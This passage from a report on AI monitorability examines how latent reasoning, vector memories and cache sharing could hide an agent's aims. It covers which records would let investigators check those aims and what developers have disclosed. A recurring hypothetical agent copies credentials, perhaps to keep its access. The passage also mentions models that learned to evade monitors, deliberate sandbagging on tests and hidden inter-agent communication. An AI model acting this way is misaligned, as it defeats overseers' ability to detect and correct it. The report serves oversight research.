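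Reading an item after an incident may require both OpenAI and its customer. Bolin explains that when customers don't want OpenAI to retain their data, OpenAI keeps the key to their encrypted reasoning but not the data itself. If the same applies to compaction, the customer would hold the item and OpenAI would hold the key, so neither could read the item alone. If the customer had deleted its copy, the key could not recover it.

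Bifrost lists OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and xAI as supporting encrypted compaction. The table shows how far along each design in this section is.

| What persists | Status | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Written summaries and notes | In use | Anyone with the log |
| Reused computation for identical text | In use at OpenAI | Anyone with the log can read the matching text |
| Encrypted compaction items | In use | The provider, if the content is text |
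| Weights updated during a run | Research models with up to 3 billion parameters | Nobody directly |
| Caches passed between models | Research prototypes | Nobody directly, once another network has converted them |
| Lasting banks of memory vectors | A possible future design, according to Sheffield and colleagues | Nobody directly |

### Slow loops and long-lived aims

Sheffield and colleagues find opaque memory somewhat less concerning than a chain of continuous thoughts because memory is a slower loop that may change only once a day. They discuss an alternative definition of depth that would ignore loops with only one step per day or week, but they consider it sensible to count them.

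For reasoning, the numbers support their view. If the 60-layer model, with a depth of 5,160 per pass, reasons in text and rewrites its memory once per session, its longest hidden path after 200 sessions is at most about a million operations, compared with about five million for 1,000 continuous thoughts. The slow loop also gives people a day to examine or erase the memory before the agent uses it again.

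A million operations is still a lot, about ten times the threshold that Fabien Roger suggested for a model that relies mainly on text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect any limit based on the number of writes to a memory to be too high to be reassuring.

An aim needs storage more than computation, so speed is also the wrong measure for it. A continuous thought disappears when the run ends unless something saves it. An inclination to keep administrator access could fit into a small part of a stored vector and influence every session for months, even if the agent never worked out anything complicated. An aim that outlasts the run in which it arose would have to be stored in the slow loop, unless the weights already contain it.

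The slow loop could also help with planning. With a vector memory, the migration agent could work on its plan briefly in each session, store the result and continue the next day. Two hundred half-hour stretches wouldn't be as productive as a single hundred-hour one, since the agent could lose much of its progress each time it compressed the plan into the memory. But it wouldn't have to write any of the plan down between stretches, as an ordinary transformer without such a memory would.

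The slow loop, however, is easier to make readable. Turning each continuous thought into words would remove the speed and detail that make the design attractive, while replacing a vector memory with a written handover requires one summary per session. The successor would lose whatever the summary left out, which could include useful knowledge about the servers, so a company whose agents work better with vectors would still have a reason to keep them.

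## What must be recorded and disclosed for a carried aim to be checked?

A company that lets its agents hand over vectors instead of written notes can still prepare for an incident, but it has to decide in advance which records to keep, since nobody can recover a seed the software never saved.

### What to keep for each carrier

The company can either keep the inputs to a hidden state and recompute it when necessary, or keep the vectors themselves. The inputs to a KV cache are text, which takes far less storage than the cache. Recomputing the cache also requires the model's weights, which take up far more space than the text, but one copy serves every agent that ran on that version.

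A recurrent state has a fixed size, so a copy takes up the same space after two days as after two minutes. If the engineers saved a copy every hour, they could start their replay less than an hour before the agent copied the credentials, so rounding errors would have little time to build up. They would still need the earlier text to find out how the agent got into that state.

A continuous thought of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 kilobytes. If the migration agent had 1,000 thoughts before each of 1,000 tool calls, its vectors would take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Saving only a seed and a step count for each stretch of thoughts would take about 10 kilobytes in total, but the replay would then have to produce a million thoughts one after another, and rounding errors could make them diverge from the originals. If the vectors are saved, the model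 can process a whole stretch in one pass because it already has every input.

The company could also save every tenth vector, which would take 1.6 gigabytes. If each thought multiplied an error by 1.1, an error made just after one saved vector would roughly double before the next saved vector replaced it. Some of the error would remain even then, because later thoughts also attend to the keys and values of the unsaved thoughts.

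A large provider running ten thousand agents like this one would produce about 160 terabytes of vectors every two days, or roughly 30 petabytes a year. It might reasonably delete most of them after a few weeks. The vectors would still be available if a company noticed the copied credentials on the third day, but probably not if it noticed them after six months.

An aim that lasts for months has to be in the weights or in a stored memory, and memories are small. Dated snapshots of a one-megabyte memory after each of 200 sessions would take about 200 megabytes in total, while saving 88 million updated weights after each session would take about 35 gigabytes in total. With the snapshots, the company would know what the memory contained on any date, even if part of the lineage was missing. It would also need the logs to work out why the memory changed.

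Snapshots can conflict with privacy rules, however. After the company deleted the log of session 40, the memory might still hold some customers' personal data. Deleting every later snapshot would protect the customers but destroy the evidence about where an aim came from. The company could avoid this by keeping personal data out of the memory, which is easier to check when the memory is text.

| Carrier | Minimum record | Saved copies that make an investigation easier |
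|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Every token, the exact weights, and the rules for shortening the context and compressing the cache | A few vectors to check the replay against |
| Recurrent state | The same, from the first token of the run | The state at regular intervals |
| Continuous thoughts | The same, plus the number of thoughts in each stretch and the seed for any noise | The thoughts themselves |
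| Memory vector | Its complete lineage | A dated snapshot after each session |
| Weights updated during a run | The starting weights, the log, the batch boundaries and the training settings | The updated weights after each session |
| Vectors from another agent | Both agents' logs, the weights of any converter, and the order of the exchanges | The vectors as the agent received them |

Even a complete record wouldn't make the vectors readable, so the engineers couldn't use it to look up why the agent copied the credentials. Text can need interpretation too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions that an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning.

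Records also can help stop an agent only if someone checks them while it is running. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running.

### Records the customer doesn't have

The migration company can't keep all these records itself if it rents its model from an AI provider. It has its prompts, the tool results and the final outputs, but not the weights and possibly not the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed providers' documentation in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic could return the reasoning in full or as a summary, and some of its models left it out by default.

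A summary can't replace the original tokens in a replay, because the model would compute different keys and values from the summary. So only the provider, or an investigator working with the provider, could rebuild the agent's state. The customer can still save the exact tool results and the time of each request, which the provider may not keep for long.

Publishing all reasoning would solve the access problem but could make the reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues worry that developers would then train models to make their reasoning "look safe", partly to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They make no recommendation either way. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, does not recommend public disclosure in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) either, for a similar reason.

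Davies and Bearman suggest giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. There is a precedent in a pilot study by the evaluation organisation METR, in which developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. An agent that uses continuous thoughts would produce no reasoning text to share, so its developers would have to include the vectors, the seeds and the means to run the model.

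### What the proposals ask for

UK AISI comes closest to asking for such records. *Loss of Oversight*, its May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In a summary, lead author Taylor says developers should keep logs "sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning model behaviours". For an ordinary transformer, this means the records in the first row of the table. For noisy soft tokens, the logs would also have to include the seeds or vectors, although the summary doesn't go into such detail.

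The same recommendation calls for developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, which would also make it easier to keep sufficient logs. Taylor lists vector memories and continued weight updates between sessions among the changes that could undermine oversight, and identifies logging and reproducibility as neglected research areas.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, and to publish the results in the system card. A company that deploys a model with a new architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor should document that decision there too. They also suggest that a company might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declined during training.

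Companies publish system cards with finished products, so outsiders may learn nothing from them about models used only internally. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would also cover internal models. It applies to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes, partly because dropping a prototype costs a company less than dropping a finished model.

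Redwood Research recommends that these companies publish approximate figures for their models' opaque serial depth and that outsiders verify them. About every six months, the companies would also share evidence about monitorability with third-party experts, who could run their own experiments. Finally, they would publish a policy on which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

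Verifiers might not need to see the secret architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the verifiers. But the verifiers would need to ask detailed questions, such as whether a looped model's loops share a cache.

The plan also covers information passed between runs. Ideally, companies would report whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's KV caches. Redwood Research asks for this separately because sharing caches could allow worrying hidden communication while adding little depth. For the migration agent and its successor, this report would be more informative than the depth of either agent.

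The plan's most demanding tests come closest to a search for a carried aim. Researchers would train a model to misbehave in a realistic way, and auditors who didn't know about the training would try to explain the model's behaviour. A full explanation would cover what the model does, when, for what purpose, and what in its training caused it. If the auditors found that the migration agent copies credentials, they would still have to establish whether it does so to keep its access or just to make backups.

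None of the proposals by Redwood Research, the Frontier Model Forum, and Korbak and colleagues would have companies save the seeds, step counts or vectors from a run. Under these proposals, outsiders would learn that an agent could reason or remember without text, but an investigator might find after an incident that the vectors no longer exist.

### Limit the design or test the model?

A company could commit to avoiding certain architectures or to deploying only models that pass tests of monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum leans towards limits on architecture. It recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until methods for reading a model's internals provide similar insight. But developers usually consider continuous thoughts because they hope for a faster or more capable model, so all else usually isn't equal.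 The Forum describes the loss of monitorability as a significant disadvantage of continuous thoughts, but one that other considerations may outweigh.

The best argument for a firmer limit is timing. A company can work out a model's depth before training it, as Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research point out, but many tests of monitorability need a trained model. By then, the company has spent a lot of money, its staff want to release the model, and changing the architecture would mean retraining it. Under that pressure, the company may well decide that a failed test was unfair or that a small fix is enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability.

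One objection to a limit is that it means asking a company to give up a useful design before anyone has shown that it does harm. Bad test results could make it easier to persuade the company to drop the design, but only if the harm shows up early. Suppose that ordinary models and a new design both start with a time horizon of 4 minutes without written reasoning, and that each generation doubles the horizon for ordinary models but triples it for the new design. The first test would show no difference. After three more generations, ordinary models would have reached 32 minutes and the new design 108, and the company might find it very expensive to switch back.

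The argument for testing is stronger where judging by depth gives the wrong result. A depth limit would not stop training from turning a model's written reasoning into gibberish, and it might rule out a harmless design. DiffusionGemma could count as far deeper than an ordinary model, yet monitors did about as well with it in tests by Engels and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues also found that reasoning in vectors is not necessarily harder to monitor, although they used small models and looked for a behaviour they already knew about.

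A test-based commitment could allow a company to deploy a model only if the model fails to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers have trained it to try. The monitor could use probes or any other tool the company uses in practice. A company whose model failed the test could improve its monitor, change its training or return to an older design. This commitment targets the outcome overseers care about and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

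The result would depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. Redwood Research's plan lists several levels of effort, ranging from a simple prompt that asks the model to avoid detection to heavy training in evading the monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models given enough reinforcement learning evaded a monitor completely. A standard that allowed unlimited training might therefore fail every model, while one that allowed only prompts could miss abilities that ordinary training would reveal. A model might also deliberately do badly on the test.

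Such a test also covers only the kinds of sabotage its designers include. Written reasoning sometimes reveals an aim that nobody had thought to look for, and a test score can't measure the loss of such discoveries. This matters a great deal for the migration agent because, until the company found the copied credentials, it had no reason to test whether the agent wanted to keep its access.

Korbak and colleagues object to firm commitments for a different reason. Training a model's chain of thought directly might make the model much safer while making its reasoning somewhat less reliable as evidence, and a promise to always preserve monitorability could rule out such training. The objection applies more to rules about training the chain of thought than to limits on depth, since a company can do this training without changing the architecture.

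The two approaches can also work together. Under Redwood Research's plan, a large increase in depth could trigger a new assessment instead of an automatic ban. Davies and Bearman say that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would go further and require developers to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. Shah and Dragan would also preserve transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to keep the older design.

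*A Concrete Roadmap* combines the two approaches in one safety argument. The developer first shows that a model can't do serious harm without written reasoning, then that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning in the text. For the migration agent, the first step might succeed for an elaborate plan to deceive the auditors, but it would fail for copying a file of credentials, which takes almost no reasoning. The company would need another safeguard against copying, such as credentials that expire when the job ends.

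The case for limiting design is stronger for memory that lasts between runs than for reasoning within one run. Most tests last hours, so they can't show what a vector memory will contain after 200 sessions. A rule that agents must write their memories and messages in text would be easy to state and fairly easy to check. It would need to apply separately from any depth limit, and it would not affect an inclination stored in the weights.

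### What developers have published

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 about five things: outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details, how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's computation, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour, and how much monitors gain from reading the reasoning. All three companies reported fully on the last and partially on the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported on each, which is true only if partial reports count.

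They found no confirmation that any frontier model uses latent reasoning, which they define as reasoning in continuous internal states. The companies have made statements on access and architecture that leave them considerable discretion.

| Developer | Access to reasoning and architecture | Published information about depth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives customers summaries of the reasoning | Says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which it has not published |
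| Anthropic | Would "generally seek" to share architecture information with outside evaluators when it is "highly relevant" to risk | None found |
| Google DeepMind | May share raw reasoning when an assessment needs it and the request is proportionate | Figures for the open Gemma and DiffusionGemma models, but none found for Gemini |

Anthropic adds that sharing information about architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail about Astra's depth, the company referred him back to its chief scientist's post on X. Google DeepMind has shown that a developer can calculate and publish depth, though it had less to protect because it had already released the models openly.

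None of the three companies appears to have published a promise to keep a model below a stated depth, or to save continuous thoughts, memory vectors or the seeds needed to rebuild them. OpenAI's limit on further declines in monitoring is unspecified and is not a limit on depth. The companies may have stricter internal rules, but a customer investigating its migration agent couldn't rely on rules it hasn't seen.

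Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose whether they train their models on the outputs of much deeper ones. A model that reasons in text might pick up some of the deeper model's dangerous tendencies this way, even though its own depth stayed low. Companies would need to report where their training data came from, because neither the agent's log nor its depth would show it.
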